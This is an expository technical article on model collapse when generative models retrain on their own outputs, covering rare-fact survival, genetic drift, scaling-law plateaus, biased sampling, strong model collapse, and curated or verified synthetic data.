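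The recursion comes from treating each occurrence as the start of a family line. In the next sample an occurrence has a random number of copies, one on average, and its line dies out when the lines of all those copies do. For rare facts the bound is almost exact. After ten rounds gₖ is 0.172, so a fact that occurred once survives with a probability of about 0.16, and one that occurred ten times with about 0.82. (The first round of resampling produces the data for generation 2, so ten rounds lead to generation 11.)

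| Occurrences in the real data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the corpus. A fact that occurs once has the same 16% chance in a corpus of a million tokens as in one of 15 trillion, so a larger corpus helps only if it contains the fact more often. A fact has an even chance of having disappeared after roughly three generations for each time it occurs, so frequent words and phrases last a very long time.

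As with the variance of the Gaussian, the average count stays constant while the typical count collapses. A fact that began with one occurrence still has one on average after ten rounds, but in 84% of cases it has none, and in the other 16% it averages about six.

Suresh and colleagues tested their bound on n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it. The models learned from the Wikitext-2 corpus and produced a million tokens in each generation. The proof covers only models that ignore the preceding words, but the bound also closely matched the number of distinct words that survived in models that use them.

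### The link to genetic drift

This counting loop is the Wright–Fisher model, and population geneticists call its random changes in frequency genetic drift. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, applied the idea to chains of learners, each inferring a pattern from the previous one's output, as in the game of Telephone. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, equates repeated retraining of n-gram models with this process and derives an effective population size for it. The relevant sample size in such a model is smaller than the corpus, because only the occurrences of a particular context help estimate the word that follows it.

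Geneticists measure diversity by the probability that two random draws differ. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies this measure to models and recalls the standard result that each round multiplies average diversity by 1 − 1/M. Overall diversity therefore lasts on the order of M generations, as the spread of the Gaussian does. With M = 1,000,000 samples per generation, ten rounds remove 0.001% of the diversity but 84% of the facts that occurred once at the start.

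In a large collection, the first item disappears much earlier than a typical item does. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the time of this first extinction by treating each item's count as an independent, continuous random process without drift. In earlier exact formulas, the number of terms doubled with each additional item. Suppose 1,000 facts each occur 100 times in the real data. A given fact has a median lifetime of about 285 rounds, but it is more likely than not that at least one of the thousand will have disappeared by round 26. In a simple self-training experiment, collapse began at the time the formula predicted for the first extinction.

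Fresh real data also correspond to immigration in genetics. Gilestro shows that when most of the data are synthetic, m real samples per generation keep about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, so ten are enough to keep 95%. The same expression gives the variance of the Gaussian, and it again depends on the number of real samples, not their share. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of one migrant per generation.

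However, ten samples do almost nothing to preserve a particular rare fact. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 real samples, even 10,000 fresh real samples per generation have only a 63% chance of including it. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items in ten topics and found that real data work better when concentrated on the topic that needs protection. Using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, compared with 7% when the same amount covered all ten.

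### Lost tails and changed scaling laws

Some facts appear far more often than others in a large corpus. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item of rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β) for some β above 1. Some items in such a distribution occur about once or not at all, however large the sample. The formula p/(2M) assumes a fixed number of parameters, each with plenty of data, so it can underestimate the loss.

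Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, calculate what happens to a learner that memorises the right answer for every item it has seen and fails on all others. A sample of M points contains most items up to a rank of about M^(1/β) and few beyond it. The missing items have a total probability of about

M^(−c), with c = 1 − 1/β

For β = 3/2, the exponent c is 1/3. A million samples cover ranks up to about 10,000 and miss about 1% of the probability. Reducing the missing share to 0.1% takes a billion samples. If the error were proportional to 1/M, it would take only ten million.

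Measured losses also fall more slowly than 1/M. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose work produced the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred language models. Their formula implies that limited data adds about 0.16 nats per token to the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This is more than six times the estimate of 0.025 nats from p/(2M), so that estimate is not a reliable upper limit for real text.

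Relations of this kind between data and error are called scaling laws, and synthetic data change them. If n earlier generations in a row each learned from M₀ samples, *A Tale of Tails* gives the test error of a model that learns from M samples of the last generation's output as approximately

M^(−c) + n · M₀^(−c)

As in linear regression, the second term doesn't shrink when the last model receives more data, so the error reaches a plateau. A model at this plateau also lacks some skills. In one of the paper's experiments, a transformer trained to compute greatest common divisors on an earlier model's answers never learned some of the divisors that a model trained on correct answers had mastered.

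The factor n comes from adding up an equal loss for each generation, which overstates the damage in a long chain. Under the survival formula, if every generation uses M samples, the missing probability at generation t is (1/gₜ)^c times its value at generation 1. Since gₜ is close to 2/t for large t, the missing probability grows only like t^c. For β = 3/2, it reaches 1.8 times its generation 1 value at generation 10 and 3.7 times at generation 100, compared with 10 and 100 times under the sum. Growth slows because the first sample removes most of the items that are easy to lose, and the rare items that survive the early rounds have more copies on average.

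Mixing in real data ends the plateau, but possibly only once the training sample is very large. If a fraction π of the training data is real and the synthetic data contain nothing beyond rank k, the error stays flat until the sample has about k^β/π points. After that it falls again, as it would for a model trained on the real data alone. With β = 3/2, k = 1,000 and 1% real data, the plateau lasts until about three million points, and until then the real data seem to have no value. A developer can also buy data about only the missing items. Such data restore the original scaling law if they start right after rank k, but they help little if they start at rank 2k, because the items in between are still missing.

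The plateau ends only if each question has a single right answer. In ordinary text many continuations are possible, and a model trained on the mixture learns the wrong proportions for them no matter how much data it has. The real data still reduce the error, but not to zero.

### The price of unlabelled data

The previous results assume a particular learning method, such as counting. Kanabar and Gastpar ask how well the best possible estimator could learn a distribution over a fixed number of categories. Each generation adds a batch of n samples to all the earlier ones. Each sample is real with probability α and otherwise comes from the previous estimate. The estimator is given α, but not which samples are real.

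In a batch of n samples where a fraction α are real, an estimator with labels showing which samples are real would have about nα to learn from. Without labels, the batch usually provides only about as much information as nα² real samples. The estimator can subtract the expected synthetic part, but this leaves the true distribution scaled down by a factor of α, and scaling it back up multiplies the variance of the sampling noise by 1/α². For example, a batch of a million samples with 1% real data contains 10,000 real samples, but without labels it provides only as much information as 100.

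If α stays constant, the error without labels falls at the same rate as with labels and is larger only by a constant factor. If α goes to zero, that factor can grow without limit. In one of the paper's examples, the number of real samples per batch rises but their share falls. If that share falls as 1/√t, missing labels multiply the expected squared error by a factor that grows like √t.

Knowing α still helps. Turgeman and Tirer analysed an unlabelled loop that treats all data alike. If its batches are equal in size and the share of real data falls as 1/√t, some error never disappears. Under the same schedule, Kanabar and Gastpar's estimator corrects for the synthetic data and brings the error to zero, though only about as fast as 1/ln t.

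Kanabar and Gastpar caution that their results do not directly apply to practice. Their lower bounds require the effective number of samples to be at least a quarter of the number of categories. This is realistic when the categories are single words but not when they are whole sentences, because there are far more possible sentences than any corpus could contain.

### Where neural networks differ from counting

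A neural network can correctly answer questions that were not in its training data. If it has learned to add, it can add two numbers that never appeared together, so resampling can remove every example of a particular sum without removing the skill. The survival probabilities therefore fit best for arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as a little-known person's date of birth.

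For these facts, a network can also do worse than a counting model, which counts every item from its first occurrence. Gilestro cites experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest, so the number of documents mattered rather than their share of the training data. If a network needs many examples to learn something, a fact that occurs only once or twice may already be missing from generation 1.

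A network also stores different facts in the same parameters, whereas a counting model keeps a separate number for each. *A Tale of Tails* includes a simple model of this, in which all facts share one d × d matrix. The facts interfere with one another, and the resulting error falls as a power of d but remains no matter how much data the model is trained on. Sharing can also help, because data about one fact can improve the parameters that related facts use.

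Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, examine generalisation without sampling noise. Their learner sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only valid strings that it hasn't seen before. An adversary may replay the learner's own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, among the examples. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate language without replay, the same number is enough with it. If the required number can vary by language, a learner can master some collections of languages without replay but not with it. The framework tests only whether strings are valid, so a learner can succeed while its output covers a small part of the language.

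Gilestro measured how far trained networks depart from pure resampling by running several of them through the same loop with a known true distribution. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than genetic drift predicts, but kept producing spurious items. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained repeatedly on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Adding a single adjustable bias to the resampling model, which shifts probability towards either unseen items or common ones, reproduced both behaviours.

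## Systematic errors in fitting and sampling

The bias that Gilestro added to the resampling model pushes it in the same direction every round. The Gaussian analysis excludes such errors by assuming that the model family contains the true distribution, that the estimator is unbiased, and that each sample comes from the unaltered fitted model. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), a theoretical study of the loop for language models, acknowledges a similar limit, since all its models are unbiased and its results therefore describe only random sampling error. Errors that repeat add up over the generations instead of partly cancelling as random errors do, and larger samples may not shrink them.

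### Sampling that favours likely outputs

Developers often avoid sampling from a language model's exact probabilities, because unlikely words can spoil a text. Several methods favour likely words instead:

- Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature τ below 1 makes likely words even likelier.
- Top-p sampling keeps the most likely words, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of p, and drops the rest.
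- Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable one it finds. (Shumailov and colleagues used it for the language-model experiment in the *Nature* paper.)

Raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/τ gives another Gaussian with the same mean and a variance of τσ². A temperature of 0.9 therefore multiplies the variance by 0.9. If every generation samples this way, ten rounds leave 0.9¹⁰ of the variance, or 35%. In the height example, the standard deviation falls from 10 cm to 5.9 cm. Larger samples can't prevent this loss, because it doesn't depend on M.

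Top-p sampling at 0.95 cuts the Gaussian off at 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which leaves 76% of the variance after one round and 6% after ten. At 0.99, 46% remains after ten rounds. A perfect beam search would return only the peak of the curve, so the variance would fall to zero after one round.

The effect on individual words is similar. Ten rounds at a temperature of 0.9 raise the odds between two words to the power 2.87. Probabilities of 60% and 40% become 76% and 24%, and a word with a probability of 1% against another word's 99% falls to about one in 500,000. Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes that word in the first round, however often it occurred in the training data. The survival probabilities for rare facts, which rise with the number of occurrences, hold only if developers sample from the model's unaltered distribution.

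Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, add such a bias to the Gaussian loop. Each new sample comes from a Gaussian with the old mean and λ times the old covariance, where λ lies between 0 and 1, so λ has the same effect as the temperature. They prove that the variance goes to zero in almost every run for any λ up to 1. A smaller λ makes it shrink faster, which also stops the random walk of the mean sooner. If the first sample is real and the bias begins with the second,

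Var(μₜ) = (σ²/M) · (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹) < σ² / (M · (1 − λ))

For λ = 0.9 the limit is 10σ²/M. With samples of 100 people, the typical error of the mean height never exceeds 3.2 cm, whereas under faithful sampling it grows without limit. Biased sampling thus stops the average error from growing without limit but makes the spread vanish faster, so whether it prevents or hastens collapse depends on which of these effects defines collapse.

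Alemohammad and colleagues found the same trade-off in image models. When they sampled faithfully, both the realism and the variety of the images declined. With λ below 1, realism held up better but variety fell faster. They repeatedly trained a diffusion model (a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step) on handwritten digits it had generated. Under faithful sampling, the digits were illegible by generation 10. With λ = 0.8, the digits stayed realistic, but their variety shrank toward a single version of each digit.

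### Real data against a sampling bias

Keeping all the old data slows this loss but doesn't stop it. Suppose M is large and each new batch has 0.9 times the variance of the pool behind it. Adding batch t then lowers the pool's variance by a fraction 0.1/t. These losses add up to about 0.1 · ln t, which grows without limit, so the variance falls roughly as t^(−0.1). It is 82% of the original at generation 10 and 52% at generation 1,000. The π²/6 bound for accumulated data doesn't apply here because it assumes faithful sampling. Alemohammad and colleagues also concluded from their image experiments that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline.

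If a fraction r of each batch is fresh real data and the loop discards everything older, the variance settles for large M at

σ² · r / (1 − (1 − r) · λ)

With biased sampling at λ = 0.9, a real share of 10% preserves 53% of the variance and a share of 1% preserves 9%. The share hardly mattered under faithful sampling, where the number of fresh real points determined how much variance survived. Under biased sampling, adding ten times as many synthetic points to the same real ones narrows the spread, even though the total sample is larger.

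### Biased estimators

A fitting error can also repeat in every generation. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, the estimator of a Gaussian mean returns the sample average plus σ/√M. In one fit, this bias is only as large as the typical random error. After t generations with a constant sample size, the random errors add up to about σ√(t/M) and the biases to σt/√M. With M = 100, the total random error at generation 100 is about 1σ and the total bias is 10σ.

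A growing sample size helps only if it grows fast enough. If generation t learns from M · tᵃ points, the biases add up to

(σ/√M) · (1 + 2^(−a/2) + 3^(−a/2) + …)

This sum is finite only for a above 2, whereas the variance from the random errors is finite for any a above 1. For a between 1 and 2, the scatter between runs therefore stays bounded while every run drifts away from the truth.

Theorem 4 in the same work generalises the example to a bias proportional to 1/M^ρ:

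| Size of the bias | Growth that prevents collapse | Growth that fails |
|---|---|---|
| ρ of 1 or more | tᵃ with any a above 1 | not covered |
| ρ between ½ and 1 | tᵃ with a above 1/ρ | tᵃ with a between 1 and 1/ρ |
| Bias that does not shrink with M | none | every schedule |

The threshold is 1/ρ because the sum of the biases is finite only if a · ρ exceeds 1. The theorem assumes that the estimator's total error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. Since the bias can't be larger than the total error, ρ is at least ½, so growth faster than t² always keeps the sum finite. If the bias is the same at every sample size, it moves the parameters by t times the bias after t rounds.

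Many maximum-likelihood estimators, such as the Gaussian variance estimator that divides by the sample size M, have a bias proportional to 1/M. The sample size therefore doesn't need to grow faster for them than for unbiased estimators.

Xu, He and Cheng also compared two estimators that have the same average squared error in each round, so a developer who judged them by their error in one round would see no difference. Both received 200 points from a Gaussian with known variance 1. The unbiased estimator averaged only 100 of them, while the biased one averaged all 200 and added 1/√200. After 100 rounds, the formulas give a typical error per coordinate of 1 for the unbiased estimator and 7.1 for the biased one. In the simulation, all the biased runs drifted in the direction of the added term.

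*Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) also finds that estimator bias worsens the loss of diversity, and it proposes a way to remove this bias from deep generative models, which slows the loss. For neural networks, researchers usually have only upper bounds on the error. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) derives such bounds for diffusion models with one hidden layer. In its analysis, the sample size M must grow as the fourth power of the generation number to control the error in a fully synthetic loop. Such fast growth would be necessary if each round added an error proportional to M^(−1/4) and all the errors pointed the same way. If the errors partly cancel, slower growth could be enough.

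### Resampling that widens the distribution

Repeated errors can also make a distribution too wide. A kernel density estimate places a bell curve with standard deviation h, the bandwidth, on every data point and averages the curves. To sample from it, one picks a data point at random and adds normal noise with variance h². Each round therefore adds h² to the variance of a generated point. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, a point generated at generation t has variance σ² + th² across all possible runs.

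If a model family can't represent the true distribution, the error can grow with each round of retraining, even with unlimited data. It stops growing after the first round only if the fitting procedure reproduces its own output. A single Gaussian fitted to two-peaked data does this from the second round on, but a kernel density estimate with a fixed bandwidth produces a wider curve every round.

The artefacts that Alemohammad and colleagues observed may have a similar cause. They repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, a face generator, on its own images, and a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each generation. The network's architecture may leave this pattern in its output. The next network would learn the pattern as part of the data and add to it.

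Kazdan and colleagues prove that the test loss of kernel density estimates diverges under replacement. Their calculation follows the average distribution over many runs. In a single run with M samples per round and bandwidth h, resampling removes about 1/M of the variance each round, so the variance levels off at about Mh² on average. With M = 100 and h = 0.2σ, that is 4σ². The centre keeps moving, in steps of typical length h. A bandwidth that shrinks to zero doesn't help under replacement, because the spread then shrinks to zero too, as in the Gaussian loop.

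If the loop keeps all its data, each new batch is only a fraction of the pool, and the variance at generation t is

σ² + h² · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

The sum grows like ln t. With h = 0.2σ, the variance at generation 100 is 1.2σ², compared with 5σ² under replacement. Kazdan and colleagues prove that the loss still diverges, but very slowly. They also show that the variance stays finite if the bandwidth shrinks in proportion to (tM)^(−1/5), a common rule for choosing it. Each round then adds an amount proportional to t^(−7/5), and the sum of these amounts is finite.

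In experiments on four standard test datasets, the loss on real data rose quickly when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed fairly stable when the synthetic data was added to it. Sometimes the accumulated synthetic data improved the fit. The synthetic points filled gaps in a small real sample, and when the initial bandwidth was too small, the added noise brought it closer to the best value.

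### A pull towards a fixed point

A repeated error can pull the parameters towards a particular value instead of carrying them away without limit. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains of learners in which each one infers a language from the previous learner's sentences. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior after seeing the data. They proved that if every learner picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior, the chain converges to the prior, and the data that started it lose all influence.

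The mean of a Gaussian with known variance shows how this happens. Suppose that each learner's prior for the mean is normal with centre m and variance σ². After seeing M points, the learner's posterior centres on

(M · sample average + m) / (M + 1)

so every round removes a fraction 1/(M + 1) of the distance to m. Let the true mean height be 170 cm and the prior centre 160 cm, with samples of 100 people. The average fitted mean is 163.7 cm at generation 100 and 160.1 cm at generation 500. Individual runs eventually scatter around 160 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, exactly as the prior prescribes. Larger samples slow the approach but don't change where it ends. If learners choose the most probable mean instead of sampling from the posterior, the runs still centre on 160 cm, but with a standard deviation of only about 7 cm.

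A pretrained model can have the same effect as a prior. Developers often start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. In a simple version of this process, fine-tuning moves the mean a fraction w of the way from its starting value to the sample average. Three ways to run the loop then behave differently:

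- If every generation starts from the same checkpoint, the fitted mean is pulled back to the checkpoint's value each time. With w = 0.9, only 35% of what the real fine-tuning data taught remains at generation 10, but the variance of the mean never exceeds 4.3σ²/M.
- If each generation continues from the previous model, nothing pulls the mean back. It follows a random walk with steps w times as long as usual.
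- If each generation trains from scratch, w is 1 and the ordinary loop results.

Starting every generation from the same checkpoint therefore preserves what that checkpoint already contains, but the rest is lost over successive generations. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) notes that earlier experiments fine-tuned language models, and it instead trains its models from scratch in every generation. Results from fine-tuning may not hold for training from scratch, or vice versa.

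Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, looked for convergence of this kind in diffusion models. They treat the loop as a Markov chain and argue that many such chains approach one stationary distribution, whatever the initial data. They measured the distance between successive generations and the distance from the original images. Both distances levelled off when they retrained a model that receives class labels, and when they repeatedly fed images back into a generator without retraining it. In a third kind of loop, which retrained a model without labels, the output was still changing after 100 generations.

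A plateau is weak evidence that loops started from different data would end in the same place. Every run of the Gaussian loop also levels off, but each ends at a different mean. To show that the starting data no longer matter, one has to start loops from different datasets and check that they end in the same place.

### Strong Model Collapse

The flaws in synthetic data can do lasting damage even in a single round of training. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study a linear regression with p weights. A share q of its M training points is synthetic. The inputs all come from the real distribution, but the synthetic labels come from slightly wrong weights. Let c² be the average squared difference between the synthetic and the true labels, not counting noise, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. With many data points per weight, the test error is approximately

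σ² · p/M + q² · c²

More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The regression treats both data sources alike, so it converges to a weighted average of the true weights and the wrong ones. This average differs from the true weights by a fraction q of the gap between the two. If q stays fixed as the dataset grows, the error levels off, an effect called strong model collapse. According to the paper's abstract, 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause it.

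At 1%, the second term is 0.0001c², so the plateau is very low. If c² equals σ², the two terms are equal at 10,000 data points per weight, compared with 100 points per weight at 10% and four at 50%. The open language models compared earlier trained on 15 to 1,100 tokens per parameter. A language model isn't a linear regression, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a 1% share of moderately flawed data would have little effect at present scales.

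The theorem covers only linear regression and networks with a fixed random first layer. It also assumes that the flaw c² stays the same however much data there is. This assumption fails in the pure resampling loop, where the flaw comes from the previous model's sampling error and shrinks when that model learns from more data, as the paper's appendix shows. The theorem doesn't contradict Turgeman and Tirer, who found that any constant share of real data brings the error of an accumulating Gaussian loop to zero, because the model that produces the synthetic data in their loop improves as the pool grows.

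Dohmatob and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is for a developer who can identify the synthetic points to give them less weight, but the best weight for them approaches zero as the dataset grows. The second is to let each newly trained model replace the source of synthetic data. Every round then multiplies the original flaw by q², and the error approaches (σ² · p/M)/(1 − q²). For q = ½ this is 1.33σ²p/M, which is lower than the 2σ²p/M from the real half alone. In the paper's simulation, however, the mixture consistently did worse than the real data alone. Some of the original flaw remained after only five rounds, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

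The paper also tests a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on a mixture of children's stories and synthetic continuations. Synthetic data made the model improve more slowly as the number of training tokens grew. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau with still more tokens, but the experiment didn't establish this. The children's stories used as real data were also generated by another language model.

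*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports larger experiments. In one round of pretraining, mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings caused no degradation at foreseeable scales. Textbook-style synthetic text often did harm, even when most of the mixture was natural. These findings are evidence against the idea that synthetic data always does harm, but they are compatible with the formula. A rephrased document takes its content from a real one, so its flaw is probably small, whereas a newly written textbook passage can differ more from natural text.

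The full formula also predicts that a small amount of synthetic data lowers the error if c² is below σ², because the extra points reduce the random error by more than their flaw adds. If c² is half of σ², the best synthetic share is about 0.5% with 100 real points per weight and 0.05% with 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma 2, Google's two-billion-parameter language model. Adding about 1,024 synthetic examples reduced the loss on real data when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but with more real examples, synthetic data almost always increased it. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data lowered the loss more than doubling the real data did.

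### Telling drift from random steps

A developer whose models get worse over the generations needs to know whether random steps or drift is responsible, because larger samples may help only against random steps. To find out, the developer can run the whole loop several times from the same real data with different random seeds, then repeat this with a larger sample size M. Random steps take the runs in different directions, and the differences between runs shrink as M grows. Drift moves all the runs the same way, and a larger M doesn't reduce it if it comes from a fixed bias.

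The next table applies this test to the variance of the Gaussian loop. It gives the range of variances in the middle two thirds of runs after ten rounds, as multiples of the starting variance.

| Sample size M | Faithful sampling | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 to 1.42 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.996 to 1.004 | 0.347 to 0.350 |

Under faithful sampling, the range closes in on 1 as M increases. At a temperature of 0.9 it closes in on 0.35.

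Comparing runs at a single sample size can be misleading. With M = 100, faithful sampling also lowers the variance of the median run by about 10% over ten rounds. That loss is systematic, but it comes from sampling error and disappears with larger samples. An estimator whose bias shrinks as 1/√M can lead to the opposite mistake. Larger samples reduce its drift, but they reduce the random scatter at the same rate, so the average displacement stays the same size relative to the differences between runs. If the steps are random and unbiased, the displacement of the mean averages zero over many runs at every sample size.

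Neural networks need one more control because their starting weights and the order of their training data are also random, and the differences these cause may not shrink as M grows. Training several networks on the same dataset measures those differences separately. The full test would suit the two-layer networks in *Model Collapse Demystified*, whose error grew almost quadratically over the generations. If drift caused that growth, separate runs should make similar mistakes on the same inputs, and averaging their predictions would leave most of the error.

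## When outputs are selected before retraining

In the Gaussian loop, every generated point goes into the next training set. In practice, people discard much of what models produce. Users of image generators keep the picture they like best, and programmers delete code that doesn't run. These choices push every generation in the same direction, as a biased estimator does, but they can also add information the model didn't have.

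### Keeping the upper half

Suppose that higher values are better, and that a developer keeps only the upper half of each large sample and fits a new Gaussian to it. The upper half of a Gaussian has mean μ + σ√(2/π) and variance σ²(1 − 2/π), so in one round the mean rises by 0.80σ and the variance falls to 36%. The next round gains 0.80 times the new, smaller standard deviation. Each round multiplies the standard deviation by 0.60, so the gains add up to

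0.80σ · (1 + 0.60 + 0.60² + …) = 0.80σ / (1 − 0.60) = 2.0σ

If the developer keeps the taller half in the height example, the fitted curve changes as follows.

| Rounds of selection | Mean (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 178.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 182.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 185.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 188.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 190.0 | 0.06 |

The outputs have improved a great deal by the chosen measure, since only about 2% of the original population was taller than 190 cm, but they are now nearly identical. Without selection, the spread takes on the order of M generations to vanish. With selection, it is nearly gone after five, and larger samples don't slow the loss.

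Stricter selection raises the mean more in total but reduces the variance faster. Keeping only the top tenth of outputs in each round raises the mean by 3.0σ in the long run, and leaves 17% of the variance after one round.

The ceiling of 2.0σ comes from the Gaussian fit, which cuts off the long upper tail of the kept half. After ten rounds, a model flexible enough to reproduce that tail would produce the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution, with a mean 3.4σ above the original mean. The mean would keep rising as long as the samples contained higher values.

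### Selection by preference

People rarely select outputs by a sharp cut-off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a user who sees K outputs and picks one of them, x, with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where the reward r(x) measures how much the user likes x. The image generator Midjourney works roughly like this. It offers four pictures, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge.

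If each generation trains only on the chosen outputs, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. The gain is proportional to the variance of e^r, so progress slows as selection removes the variation it depends on. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum and the variance of the reward vanishes. If the first model gives the best-liked outputs a positive probability, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs.

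The theorem therefore allows some variety to survive, because outputs that users like equally well keep their original proportions. This result depends on assuming infinite samples and a model that can represent any distribution. With finite samples, those proportions would drift randomly, as they do without selection.

For large K, each round simply multiplies the probability density by e^r and rescales it. Suppose users prefer heights near 180 cm, with r(x) = −(x − 180)²/200. After t rounds, the population that started at 170 cm has

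mean = (170 + 180t)/(1 + t) and standard deviation = 10/√(1 + t)

which is 179.1 cm and 3.0 cm after ten rounds. If the reward instead rose in a straight line without end, the mean would climb by the same amount every round and the spread would stay the same. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the reward has an upper limit.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this limit matches reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to tune language models. That method maximises a reward learned from human ratings, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Retraining on curated data for t rounds has the same result as using a penalty with weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round without anyone adjusting it.

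### Adding real data to a curated loop

Ferbach and colleagues also study a loop in which each training set mixes real data with λ times as much curated output. The average of e^r then stays above its value in the real data, and if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the real distribution never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

When users choose among four images, this guarantee holds only if curated output makes up less than a quarter of the training set. If it makes up 10%, the limit is 0.41 nats.

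Under the upper-half rule, the mean height can keep rising if there is too little real data. If 80% of each training set is fresh real data and the rest is the taller half of the model's output, the mean settles at 172 cm. At 10% real data, it reaches about 223 cm after ten rounds and keeps rising. The real and selected points form two groups, and a single bell curve fitted to both is wider than either, so the next selection includes more extreme heights. In the Gaussian loop, the mean keeps rising when the real share is below 44%. A more flexible model has nearly the same threshold. If less than half of the training data is real, more than half of it lies above the old median, so the median rises in every round. Without selection, any constant share of fresh real data kept the mean's error bounded.

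In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model's output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the output grew increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the training data was real, the shares stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

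Real data protect less well when people select outputs maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a CIFAR-10 model against people who deliberately chose the wrong images. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* shows that curating outputs with several reward functions, which represent different preferences, can preserve diversity without any real data.

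### How good a verifier must be

A preference has no right answer, but a label or a calculation does, and a verifier that checks it will make mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how many mistakes are tolerable. A model labels data points as one of two classes and gets a fraction p wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A new classifier trained on unlimited kept data then becomes perfectly accurate if

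p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is larger. The condition means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data, since (1 − p)φ > pψ is the same inequality. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones tolerates an error rate of up to 75%. Without a verifier the limit is 50%.

The jump from perfect to useless depends on having two classes and infinite data, but the threshold was also informative in a more complicated task. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, then trained new models on its answers. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers was worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled, and the new model beat the original even when the verifier rejected just under half of the wrong answers.

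A more capable model isn't always a better verifier. When Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, selecting among them with the stronger Llama-3 worked no better than choosing at random. Selecting them by word overlap with human-written summaries worked best. Training on the top eighth of the synthetic summaries beat training on all the human ones, but choosing that eighth required the human summaries.

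A verifier's mistakes matter more if they all point the same way. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study linear regression with a verifier that accepts answers close to those its own, slightly wrong weights predict. At first, filtering lowers the model's error because it removes random scatter. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the verifier's weights, and it does so faster if the verifier is stricter. The chains of Bayesian learners converged to their prior in much the same way.

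Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier scored as most realistic. The verifier was a second network trained on 60,000 real digits. The generator's Fréchet inception distance, an error score where lower is better, fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Through selection, the generator had gained much of what the verifier learned from the larger dataset. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

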